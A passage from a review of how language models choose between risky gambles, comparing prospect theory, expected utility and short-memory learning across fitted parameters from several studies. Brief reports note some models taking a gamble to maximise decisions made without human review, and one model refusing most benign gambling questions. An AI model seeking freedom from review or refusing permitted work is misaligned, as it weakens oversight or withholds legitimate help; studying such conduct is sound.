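| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | 46% | 47% |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 | 9% | under 1% |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 41% | 34% |

In the first pair, even 100 outcomes give almost no evidence about which option is better. Asking a model about the same history more times does not help, because the history has the same sampling error in every query.

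Ge and colleagues asked each model 324 questions, counting both orders of the options and three styles of answer. They asked each question 10 times at temperature 1, and increasing the number of repetitions to 50 changed the results little.

The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Across all questions, their choice frequencies had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff. For the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the experimenters picked problems on which people are known to depart from expected utility. Neither group of models closely resembled people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with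 a correlation of 0.42 between its choice frequencies and people's.

All seven of these models chose less like the expected-payoff chooser when they read histories instead of descriptions. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, chose more like the expected-payoff chooser when they read histories.

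### What the fitted parameters mean

Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to these choices. It raises each payoff to a power, the payoff exponent, and converts probabilities into decision weights with the 1992 formula, whose γ is the weighting exponent. If both exponents equal 1, the chooser ranks gambles by expected value. If the weighting exponent is below 1, the chooser gives small probabilities too much weight. The logit rule turns values into choice probabilities, with separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses, each limited to between 0.01 and 1,000.

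Each cell below gives the value for descriptions, then the value for histories. The last column is the correlation between fitted and observed choice frequencies.

| Chooser | Payoff exponent | Weighting exponent | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86, 0.99 | 0.81, 1.00 | 832, 1,000 | 711, 346 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.99 | 815, 147 | 857, 100 | 0.96, 0.94 |
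| GPT-5.1 | 0.87, 1.01 | 0.81, 0.99 | 1,000, 460 | 802, 1,000 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89, 1.07 | 0.80, 0.98 | 221, 4.8 | 244, 23 | 0.71, 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86, 0.83 | 0.82, 0.72 | 181, 11 | 149, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93, 1.57 | 0.89, 0.82 | 27, 2.6 | 42, 14 | 0.87, 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79, 1.53 | 2.17, 0.74 | 205, 0.01 | 0.01, 39 | 0.55, 0.58 |
| People | 0.87, 0.98 | 0.79, 0.92 | 96, 7 | 0.01, 7 | 0.79, 0.53 |

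For descriptions, the reasoning models' exponents look like mild prospect theory, with diminishing sensitivity and overweighted small probabilities. GPT-5.1's choices cannot distinguish this from plain expected value, because there were only six and the model made them almost without variation. Its estimated exponents of 0.87 and 0.81 favour the same option as expected value in all six choices, and so do exponents of 1.33 and 1.16. That is why the estimates lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals, which run from 1.28 to 1.35 and from 1.14 to 1.22. The choices do rule out Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 values, which would reverse four of the six.

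Histories give more precise estimates of the exponents, because the share of each payoff varies from one random history to the next. GPT-5.1's intervals for histories are 0.99 to 1.03 and 0.96 to 1.02, and the other two reasoning models' exponents are also very close to 1. This is good evidence that these three models chose roughly by the average payoff in the history.

A second problem affects the more common version of prospect theory, which has one decisiveness parameter and a loss-aversion factor. When every payoff in a question is a loss, the factor multiplies both options' values, and decisiveness multiplies the difference between them. Only the product of the two affects the choice, so a factor of 2 with a decisiveness of 50 gives the same choice probabilities as a factor of 1 with a decisiveness of 100. Ge and colleagues avoided this by using separate decisiveness parameters for gains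 and losses.

The two versions can give very different parameter estimates for the same choices. For people's choices from descriptions, the usual version gives a payoff exponent of 0.04 and a loss-aversion factor of 66, which would mean extreme risk aversion. The other version gives a payoff exponent of 0.87 with the same average squared error, 0.004. For DeepSeek-Chat's choices from histories, the weighting exponent is 0.72 in one version, which would mean the model overweights rare events, and 2.51 in the other, which would mean it greatly underweights them. The conversational models' fits to histories are also poor, so their parameters are weak evidence for any theory.

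### The effect of mathematical training

The seven commercial models differ in many ways, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models from the same family. When given descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a decisiveness of 57 for gains and 0.01, the lowest value allowed, for losses. The version trained for mathematics had values of 1,000 and 403, and chose much more like the expected-payoff chooser. The conversational and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed the same contrast. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

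The advantage did not always hold when models chose from histories of outcomes. The decisiveness of the Qwen2.5 mathematics model fell to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses, while that of the larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking stayed at 668 and 585, with a weighting exponent of 0.88. Nearly all the open reasoning models changed more between formats than the commercial ones did.

Olmo 3 complicates the explanation because its conversational 7B version was trained from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, and that checkpoint already chose by expected payoff when it read descriptions of the options.

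Despite its mathematical training, the model later chose like a conversational model. How a model chooses may depend on whether it still works through the numbers before it answers.

Asking for a mathematical explanation did not reliably have this effect. Conversational models' choices were often less in line with expected payoff when the prompt asked for a mathematical explanation than when it asked for a one-sentence explanation. But the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model that answered in that order would calculate only after choosing. Ge and colleagues did not test asking for the explanation first.

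### How many outcomes a model effectively uses

Experiments with coin tosses and letter counts measure effective memory more directly, although they do not involve gambles. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had small open models predict the next toss from the tosses so far. They assumed that each toss has a fixed fraction, d, of the weight of the toss after it, and found the value of d that best fitted each model's predictions. The weights add up to 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d), which is the equivalent number of fully remembered tosses. The fitted values of d ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, equivalent to between 1.4 and 11 tosses.

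These figures may understate what the models can remember, because the coin landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 tosses and 25% for the next 50, and it is sensible to forget old tosses when a coin has changed. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, also found discounting in small models, using dice and numerical data that changed in a similar way halfway through.

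Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models a record of tosses from a coin with a fixed probability of heads, followed by 16 new tosses, and measured how strongly the models' estimates responded to each part. An ideal observer with no initial opinion would give a record of 64 tosses four times as much weight as the 16 new ones, so the record would count as much as 64 new tosses. For the nine models, it counted as much as 20 to 53. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

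That is a much longer memory than one or two tosses, but the measure only compares the weight of old evidence with that of new evidence, and doesn't show how much the model uses either. The estimates of the three smallest models hardly responded to a record of 64 tosses unless the models counted first. When the prompt gave only the number of heads and tails, the same evidence had the weight of between 9 and 151 observations. Once a model had reasoned and written down the counts, 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either format.

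In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) found a similar effect of reasoning. They showed seven open models 20 to 60 letters, one per message, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and the models did little better than guessing. When they reasoned first, every position had nearly equal influence. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the letters and counted them again.

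The models did not learn from feedback to do this without reasoning. They played ten games in one conversation and were told after each whether their answer was right. Over the ten games, their direct answers became more confident but less accurate, and depended even more on the latest letters.

A model may also ignore the payoffs in its prompt. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) kept the record of a model's past attempts fixed and varied the rewards attached to them. The rewards affected performance in only 14 of 360 combinations of task and model. Showing the model an attempt affected what it did next more than the attempt's reward did. If the same happened with gambles, a longer history might lead a model to copy past choices without learning which gamble pays more.

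### One bad outcome after hundreds of good ones

The most recent models can give a single outcome very little weight when they have a summary of a long record. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a choice between two software tools. A log gave each tool's success rate over its last 180 to 365 runs, which was 80% to 93% for the better tool and 50% to 70% for the worse one. The models also learned that the better tool had just failed.

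A learner that remembers only the most recent outcome would tend to switch. The models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time when the prompt also contained an irrelevant note, compared with 11.6% when it instead contained a lesson that the same model had written about the failure in an earlier session. The lesson added no evidence, since the log and the failure were already in the prompt.

The effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 otherwise. It also varied between models, from below 10 points for the five Claude and GPT models to 35 for one of the others. So most of the models Nakayashiki tested could respond to either the long-run rate or one recent failure, depending on what else was in the prompt.

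### Whether longer histories lead to expected utility

If a language model behaves like Perepelitsa's learner and uses its whole history, its choices should agree better with expected utility as h grows. Horowitz and Plonsky's 100 rounds provide an early test, since h rose from 0 to 99. In most conditions, the models chose the option with the higher expected value about as often at the end as at the start. The clearest improvement came from Gemini 1.5 Flash in the last two tasks, when every prompt included the full history.

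Ge and colleagues report more favourable results. The choices of the commercial conversational models agreed better with expected payoff after 100 outcomes than after 20, and better still with a description, which they treat as an infinitely long history. The commercial reasoning models changed less. However, the comparison covers only two history lengths, with four random histories of each length per question. A description also differs from a history in more than length, because it states the probabilities and the model doesn't have to count outcomes.

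Sampling error could also explain part of the improvement. In the pair with a sure 3,500, a model that always chose the option with the higher average in the history would pick the worse option in about 9% of histories with 20 outcomes and in under 1% of those with 100. Its agreement with the true expected values would therefore rise with h, even though it chose the same way throughout. This explanation does not apply if the benchmark is the average payoff in the history.

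Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, avoided this difficulty by scoring models against the averages in the record. They listed past rewards of 0 or 1 for five buttons and asked which button had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do worse as the list grew, because they had more to process. GPT-5 mini always answered correctly, however long the list was. But the question only tests whether a model can find the best average, and a model that can might still prefer a safer option when asked which it would take.

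These results give only limited support to convergence with h. The reasoning models already choose nearly according to the average payoff with 20 outcomes, so a longer history mainly gives them a more accurate average. For models that answer directly, the trend with h differs between experiments, and some of these models respond mostly to the latest outcomes however many the prompt contains. None of these experiments both varied h widely and asked models which of two risky options they preferred.

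Testing whether a model maximises expected payoff is also stricter than testing whether it maximises expected utility. With u(x) = √x, an 80% chance of 5,000 has an expected utility of about 56.6, and a sure 3,500 has about 59.2. A model that maximised expected utility with this function would take the sure amount however long its history was, and Ge and colleagues' benchmark would count that choice as a departure from rationality.

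## Language models choosing between described gambles

When a prompt states every payoff and probability, the model has no outcomes to learn from, so its choice frequencies depend on the prompt, its weights and the sampling settings. In November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of made-up currency and a sure 5 to 15 tokens, with no reasoning outside its reply.

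Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions showed no steady trend. The average for the nano models, the smallest, fell from 8.97 at GPT-4 to 7.06 at GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, however, all three sizes were within half a token of what the paper calls perfect risk neutrality. The benchmark includes neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, so the trend may not hold for the newest models.

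### Why 9.5 counts as neutral

The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, so 9.49 looks slightly risk averse. The paper doesn't explain why it counts 9.49 as neutral, but the likely reason is the tie at 10. A risk-neutral model prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens, prefers a sure 11 to the gamble, and is indifferent at 10. If it always takes the sure option in a tie, it switches from the gamble to the sure option between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. If it always gambled in a tie, the curve would cross at 10.5.

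Other results fit this explanation. When Mikaelson's group offered plain money gambles of many sizes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash always switched to the gamble at the first sure amount below its expected value. The explanation also casts doubt on the paper's description of GPT-4.1 mini as risk seeking. The model had a certainty equivalent of 10.02, but a risk-neutral model that broke ties at random would have the same one.

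Steps of one token are also coarse. A model that valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens would give the same eleven answers as one that valued it at 9.9. Smaller steps could separate the two, but more runs would not, because each model would already give the same answer on every run at any given amount.

### Repeated runs and changes to the prompt

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested four recent models from different companies, each with its default reasoning. The first column of the table gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across repeated runs. The other columns give the largest shift, in tokens, after a change that should not matter. The rewording figures exclude the most extreme fifth of the versions.

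| Model | Variation across runs | Sure amounts shown together or separately | Order of the options | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 1.459 | 0.950 | 0.860 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

A larger figure means less stability, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Its variation across runs is still small, since a standard deviation of 0.312 with 50 runs per amount implies a standard error of about 0.04 tokens. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved the result by more than 30 times that much.

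Most of the newest models went from almost never choosing the sure option to almost always choosing it between two neighbouring amounts. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched more gradually in several tests, as people usually do.

### Stakes, beneficiaries and stories

Nearly risk-neutral choices over 20 tokens did not predict choices over millions of dollars. In another of the group's experiments, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. The share rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The less capable Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every size.

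The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so poor arithmetic cannot explain the caution. Expected utility can explain at least some of it. Someone who already has $6 million and maximises the expected logarithm of their total wealth would give up almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble and 8% to avoid the $10 million one. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the pattern from human text, since people also become more cautious as stakes rise, or learned caution from safety training.

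Some models' choices also depended on who would receive the tokens. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble was 9.10 when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a person. Kimi K3's fell from 9.60 to 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases. When the prompt said that the tokens would determine something further, such as computing power or money, eight of the nine models (all but GPT-5.6 Sol) changed their choices, nearly always towards the sure amount.

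The group then put gambles into thirteen realistic stories. Most models stayed close to risk neutral in most of them, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. In one story, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of 80 or 10. In one reply, Opus 5 took the sure 14, noting that the gamble had a higher average of 45 but arguing that independence was not something to maximise. When the sure option was 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the same average and took the gamble. Opus 5's choice does not necessarily violate expected utility theory, which allows a chooser to place little or no value on extra autonomy.

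Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the comparison. It always refused when the tokens were for itself, and refused 69% of the time when they were for a person. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. A choice frequency calculated only from the questions it answered could therefore be badly misleading.

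### Evidence that models calculate expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues argue that newer models are more stable and closer to risk neutral because they more often choose by calculating expected value, which gives the same result however the question is worded. The older OpenAI models also moved closer to risk neutral when calculation was made easier. They were less risk averse when they wrote out their reasoning, and when all the sure amounts were shown together.

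The group also compared the written replies of older and newer models from seven families. Two other language models classified all 13,538 replies that chose the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those that chose the higher one. The classifiers were not given the name of the model that wrote each reply.

The older models could already do the arithmetic. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which they chose against it. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 at 62%, GPT-4o at 52% and Llama 3.3 at 31%. Outside the GLM family, miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's choices against expected value. Older models were more likely than newer ones to calculate the expected value and then choose against it because of details in the story. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from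 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

The paper acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice. The experimental results independently support the explanation, but only for models that are close to neutral. Claude Opus 5 also calculates expected values, but often treats them as one consideration among several.

### What even odds leave out

Every gamble in the benchmark has two equally likely outcomes, so, as with the coin flip for $200, a result can fit both prospect theory and expected utility. For example, GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 fits both the 1992 formulas of prospect theory and expected utility with u(x) = x^0.71.

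Neutrality at even odds doesn't rule out distorted probabilities either. Suppose a chooser values payoffs linearly and gives a 50% chance its true weight, but treats a 5% chance as if it were 14%. It would look neutral in the token test but would still pay $14 for a 5% chance of $100. An experimenter would have to vary the probabilities from very low to very high to detect this. Measuring loss aversion would also require gambles that mix gains with losses, which the token test does not include.

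### Reports of choices that resemble prospect theory

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reports that prospect theory often predicts language models' choices. The experiment used GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each story offered three options with the same expected value: a sure half point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points. Each story had two versions, one describing a threat and the other an opportunity, and each model answered each version 25 times.

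The table pools the five models. The last column gives the share of replies that calculated expected values, as classified by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Story | Chose the sure option, threat | Chose the sure option, opportunity | Calculated expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8% | 89% | 47% |
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% | 26% |
| Naval crisis | 24% | 55% | 32% |
| Border dispute, in French | 25% | 40% | 28% |
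| Business merger | 66% | 62% | 72% |
| Trade route | 88% | 82% | 20% |
| Career change | 87% | 42% | 80% |

In the first four stories, the models took more risk under threat, which is consistent with prospect theory. The threat made little difference in the merger and trade stories, and in the career story all five models took less risk under threat. Payne concludes that models learn attitudes to risk from human language, and that these attitudes depend on the kind of situation described.

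The championship result has a simpler explanation. The score is tied in the opportunity version, but in the threat version the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to gamble when far behind. This reason appears in a GPT-4o reply that Payne quotes, although none of the options could close a 15-point gap.

The military results resemble prospect theory only loosely. Both versions describe the options as gains of territory, and only the surrounding story suggests a loss. If the options are treated as ways to reduce a possible loss of two points, the 1992 formulas favour the riskiest one, a 25% chance of avoiding the whole loss. In the three English-language stories about conflicts between states, the models chose that option once in 720 decisions. Under military threat they mostly chose the middle option, which the formulas do not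 rank first in either version.

The 25 repetitions reliably show that two particular texts produce different choice frequencies, but they can't show that losses in general have this effect, because each story has only one threat version and one opportunity version.

Payne's findings are also compatible with a model that calculates expected value. All three options have the same expected value, so such a model could still choose between them based on the story. o3 calculated expected values correctly in about 85% of its replies to the military stories, and still took more risk under threat. In the token test, only one of the eleven sure amounts produces a tie. The same model could therefore look risk-neutral in the token test and sensitive to gains and losses in Payne's experiment.

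When Payne removed the stories and used mathematical notation, the difference between gains and losses disappeared. GPT-4o and o3 rated the options equal in 396 of 400 replies. But these prompts included an instruction to maximise expected value, so they did not test the models' own attitudes. When the prompt required a single choice, both models chose the sure option in every valid reply. This supports the explanation of why 9.5 tokens counts as neutral.

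### How well prospect theory fits

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the whole of prospect theory, not only the framing effect, from choices between gambles with stated probabilities. The average error is the mean gap between predicted and observed choice frequencies. The fit score is 0 for a formula that predicts no better than a coin toss and 1 for one that predicts perfectly.

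| Chooser | Payoff exponent | Loss-aversion factor | Weighting exponent | Average error | Fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 33 points | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 16 points | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 5 points | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 26 points | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 16 points | 0.23 |
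| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 12 points | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 13 points | 0.23 |
| People, from earlier work | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |

The paper accepts a fit if its average error is at most 20 points and its fit score is at least 0.10. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B fail both tests. The five models that pass differ widely. Two have weighting exponents far above 1, which means they strongly underweight small probabilities, and the five loss-aversion factors range from almost zero to 4.

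Even the payoff exponents, which look consistent, are hard to interpret. The fitting method has no separate parameter for how randomly a model answers, so the payoff exponent has to account for that too. For a choice between a sure 50 and a sure 40, the formula predicts that a model with an exponent of 1 picks the 50 almost every time, but that a model with an exponent of 0.5 picks it only 68% of the time. A model that answers erratically can therefore appear to have strongly diminishing sensitivity to money.

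The prompts also told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, so the estimates for these models describe how they choose without a method they might normally use.

Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". They first found the probability that each model treated as equivalent to each phrase, so that the gambles stayed roughly the same. The models' choices became less consistent and the estimated parameters changed. Estimates from numerical gambles may therefore not apply to gambles described in ordinary prose, which seldom gives exact odds.

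Results on loss aversion also conflict. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports that models weighted gains and losses roughly equally in their choices, even though their ratings of gains and losses were asymmetric.

Other utility formulas do not fit every model either. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many of them to the choices of six small open models and tested each formula on new gambles. The best formula for each model predicted 94% of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 83% of those of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, both trained to follow instructions, but only 60% to 75% for the other four models. Prospect theory's value function was one of the formulas tested but was not the best fit for any model. These fits weighted payoffs by their stated probabilities, so the comparison did not test probability weighting.

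A low score may reflect randomness in a model's choices rather than the more complicated rule that the paper suggests. If a model picks its favoured option only 60% of the time, even the correct formula can predict only 60% of its choices. Repeating each question would show whether the choices were random or the formula was wrong.

### Consistency across different tasks

A model's attitude to risk might be consistent even if no standard formula describes it. Sun and colleagues looked for such consistency in three tasks that do not state the odds: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, assigning urgency to a patient, and investing money. Each model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its actions into five levels of caution. They then estimated how boldly each model acted at a given danger rating.

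The six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in the medical and investment tasks. Grok 4 was the most cautious in both but the most aggressive in the drone task, while the other five kept the same order in all three tasks.

Leaving out the exception after seeing the results is unlikely to have created false agreement here. If the rankings were random, the chance that the six models include one whose removal leaves the other five in the same order across all three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400.

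The models could keep the same order from most to least cautious even if all of them were more careful in medicine than in investing. Their order was not stable when they were ranked by how strongly they responded to increasing danger. The drone result is also harder to interpret as an effect of perceived danger on action, because the models rated the danger only after the flight.

All six models fell within a narrower range than the 100 people who did the same tasks. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on many people's feedback pulls models towards an average attitude, but they did not test this.

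### Whether reasoning simulates payoffs

Language models might simulate a series of payoffs while they reason, as Perepelitsa suggested people might. If so, longer reasoning could bring their choices closer to expected utility theory.

The sharp switches in the token test make this unlikely for the most neutral models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, switches cleanly from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens. Suppose a model imagined 20 random coin flips in each reply and compared their average payoff with a sure 9 tokens. The average would often fall below 9 by chance, and the model would take the sure amount about a third of the time. To choose the gamble in 99% of replies, it would have to imagine about 540 flips per reply.

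A simulation without real randomness could also produce a clean switch. Foster's models tended to alternate between two equally likely letters, and a model that imagined alternating wins and losses would quickly reach an average of 10. But in the replies quoted by Mikaelson and colleagues, and in many of those quoted by Payne, the models multiply payoffs by probabilities directly. If queried again, they would only repeat that calculation.

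Models that calculate are not always risk-neutral. In 82 of the replies that Mikaelson's group examined, mostly about investing a pension fund, the model went beyond a simple average and calculated something specific to the situation, such as wealth after ten years of compound growth. In 29 of these replies, it still chose the option with the lower simple expected value.

### Training on text, mathematics and gambles

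Training is the other possible source of experience. Payne argues that models absorb human attitudes to risk from text. Framing effects varied across stories, which fits this explanation, since a model that had only memorised prospect theory would probably gamble under threat in every story. But none of Payne's experiments varied the training data.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tested six models, which allows a rough comparison between versions trained only to continue text and versions also trained to follow instructions. The choices of the text-only versions were harder to predict, with accuracy of 70% compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 75% compared with 83% for Qwen2.5 7B. Training on human text alone therefore did not give these small models a clear utility function, and later training made their choices more systematic.

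Mathematical training may encourage models to choose by expected value, as Ge and colleagues concluded from their comparison of open models. But mathematical ability is not enough, because the older models in Mikaelson's study calculated expected values correctly and then often chose the option with the lower one. Newer models are also not always more risk-neutral. GLM-5.2 departed from expected value more often than its predecessor, and Claude Opus 5 is more cautious than other leading models. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that greater scale does not inevitably make models risk-neutral, and leave open which kind of training does.

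Training on gambles can give models very different attitudes to risk. Wang, Li and Chen chose several target utility functions, generated choices from each, and trained the six models to reproduce those choices. Their most effective method was direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the target answer relative to the alternative. They then tested the models on new gambles. The last column gives the highest possible accuracy, which is below 100% because the target choices include randomness.

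| Target | Accuracy across the six models | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, moderately risk averse | 85% to 92% | 94% |
| Strongly risk-seeking utility | 94% to 98% | 99.9% |
| Prospect theory's value function | 85% to 93% | 95% |

The models learned prospect theory's value function about as well as logarithmic utility, so more training on gambles does not by itself push a model towards ordinary risk aversion or neutrality. The target answers determine which risk attitude the model learns, as they did when Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards chosen risk-aversion coefficients.

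The new attitudes carried over only partly to other situations. On a questionnaire about risky behaviour, the version trained to seek risk scored highest on willingness to take financial risks. The trained versions differed much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life.

Prompts had weaker or less precise effects. Telling Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to be aggressive moved its score on a standard questionnaire about financial risk from "average" to "high", and telling it to be cautious moved the score to "low". But showing a model up to 40 choices generated by a target utility function did not help it match that function on new gambles.

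Like Buchanan and Foster's model, and unlike Perepelitsa's learner, these models learned from choices generated by a formula and never received a gamble's payoff.

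## Telling the explanations apart

Researchers have to use a model's choices to work out which theory describes it, because they cannot tell from its training. The same choice frequencies might arise because the model maximises expected utility with random error, follows prospect theory with random error, or reacts to recent payoffs like Perepelitsa's learner.

| Test | Expected utility with error | Prospect theory with error | Short-memory rule |
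|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent of a 5% chance of $100 | $5 | about $10 | about $3.70 |
| Takes an even bet of winning or losing $100 | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| Takes an even bet of winning or losing $1,000 | 50% | 21% | 50% |
| Picks a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 | 27% | 78% | 48.8% |
| Picks a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000 | 44% | 44% | 49.0% |

The expected-utility and short-memory columns assume linear utility, and the prospect-theory column uses the 1992 formulas. Expected utility and prospect theory both turn values into choices with the logit rule and a noise scale of 200, measured in dollars for expected utility and in units of value for prospect theory. The short-memory learner has k = 1 and uses the ratio version of the rule, except for the even bets, which involve losses and so require the exponential version.

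One gamble is rarely enough to tell the two theories apart, because expected utility allows many utility functions. For example, an expected-utility chooser with u(x) = x^1.3 values a 5% chance of $100 at about $10, the same value the prospect-theory formulas give. Adding a coin flip for $200 or nothing separates the two, because this chooser values it at about $117, while the prospect-theory formulas give $75.

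Refusing an even bet does not prove loss aversion either, since any expected-utility chooser with a concave utility function would refuse it. The size of the gain a chooser demands is more informative. Someone who has $10,000 and maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth would need a gain of about $101 to risk $100 on a coin flip. The median participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment wanted $202 for the same risk.

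The short-memory learner is the hardest to recognise. An expected-utility chooser with u(x) = x^0.91 also values the 5% gamble at $3.70, and it values the coin flip at $93, close to the learner's $91. Ordinary measurements could hardly distinguish the two using gains alone. The learner becomes risk seeking for losses, but so does an expected-utility chooser with an S-shaped utility function. Only the learner's next choice depends on its last payoff, which is the clearest difference between them.

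### The common-ratio test

The choices between $3,000 and $4,000 form a common-ratio test, because the second pair divides both winning probabilities by the same number. With linear utility, the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $3,200, which is $200 more than the sure amount. Dividing by four leaves $800 against $750, a difference of $50. The logit rule gives these shares for the $3,000 option:

first pair: 1 / (1 + e^(200/200)) = 27%

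second pair: 1 / (1 + e^(50/200)) = 44%

The share moves towards 50% but cannot cross it. The same is true of any utility function with u(0) = 0, because quartering the probabilities quarters the difference in expected utility. A risk-averse chooser who takes the sure $3,000 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) should take the 25% chance of $3,000 about 59% of the time (odds of √2 to 1).

The movement comes from the logit rule, not from expected utility. Under Luce's ratio rule, the share would be 48.4% in both pairs (3,000/6,200 and 750/1,550). Stott found that the ratio rule also performed well on people's choices, although the best combination of functions used the logit rule. A test of expected utility should therefore check whether the modal choice changes, not whether the two shares are equal.

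In prospect theory the modal choice does change. The formulas value $3,000 at about 1,148 and $4,000 at about 1,479, so the comparisons are:

first pair: 1,148 against 0.607 × 1,479 = 898

second pair: 0.291 × 1,148 = 334 against 0.261 × 1,479 = 386

The $3,000 option is ahead by 250 in the first pair and behind by 52 in the second. With a noise scale of 200, the chooser picks it 78% of the time in the first pair and 44% of the time in the second. Prospect theory and risk-neutral expected utility both predict 44% in the second pair, so an experimenter who asked only that question could not tell which is right.

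For Perepelitsa's learner, the sure $3,000 has an expected utility of 3,000 and the gamble has 3,200. The chances of leaving each are:

leave(sure $3,000) = 3,200/9,200 = 0.348

leave(80% of $4,000) = 0.8 × 3,000/10,200 + 0.2 × 3,000/6,200 = 0.332

The long-run share of the sure option is 0.332/(0.332 + 0.348), or 48.8%. In the second pair the expected utilities are 750 and 800:

leave(25% of $3,000) = 0.25 × 800/4,550 + 0.75 × 800/1,550 = 0.431

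leave(20% of $4,000) = 0.2 × 750/5,550 + 0.8 × 750/1,550 = 0.414

This gives a share of 49.0%, again below half, so a clear reversal with these amounts would be evidence against both this version of the rule and expected utility.

### Random error that imitates prospect theory

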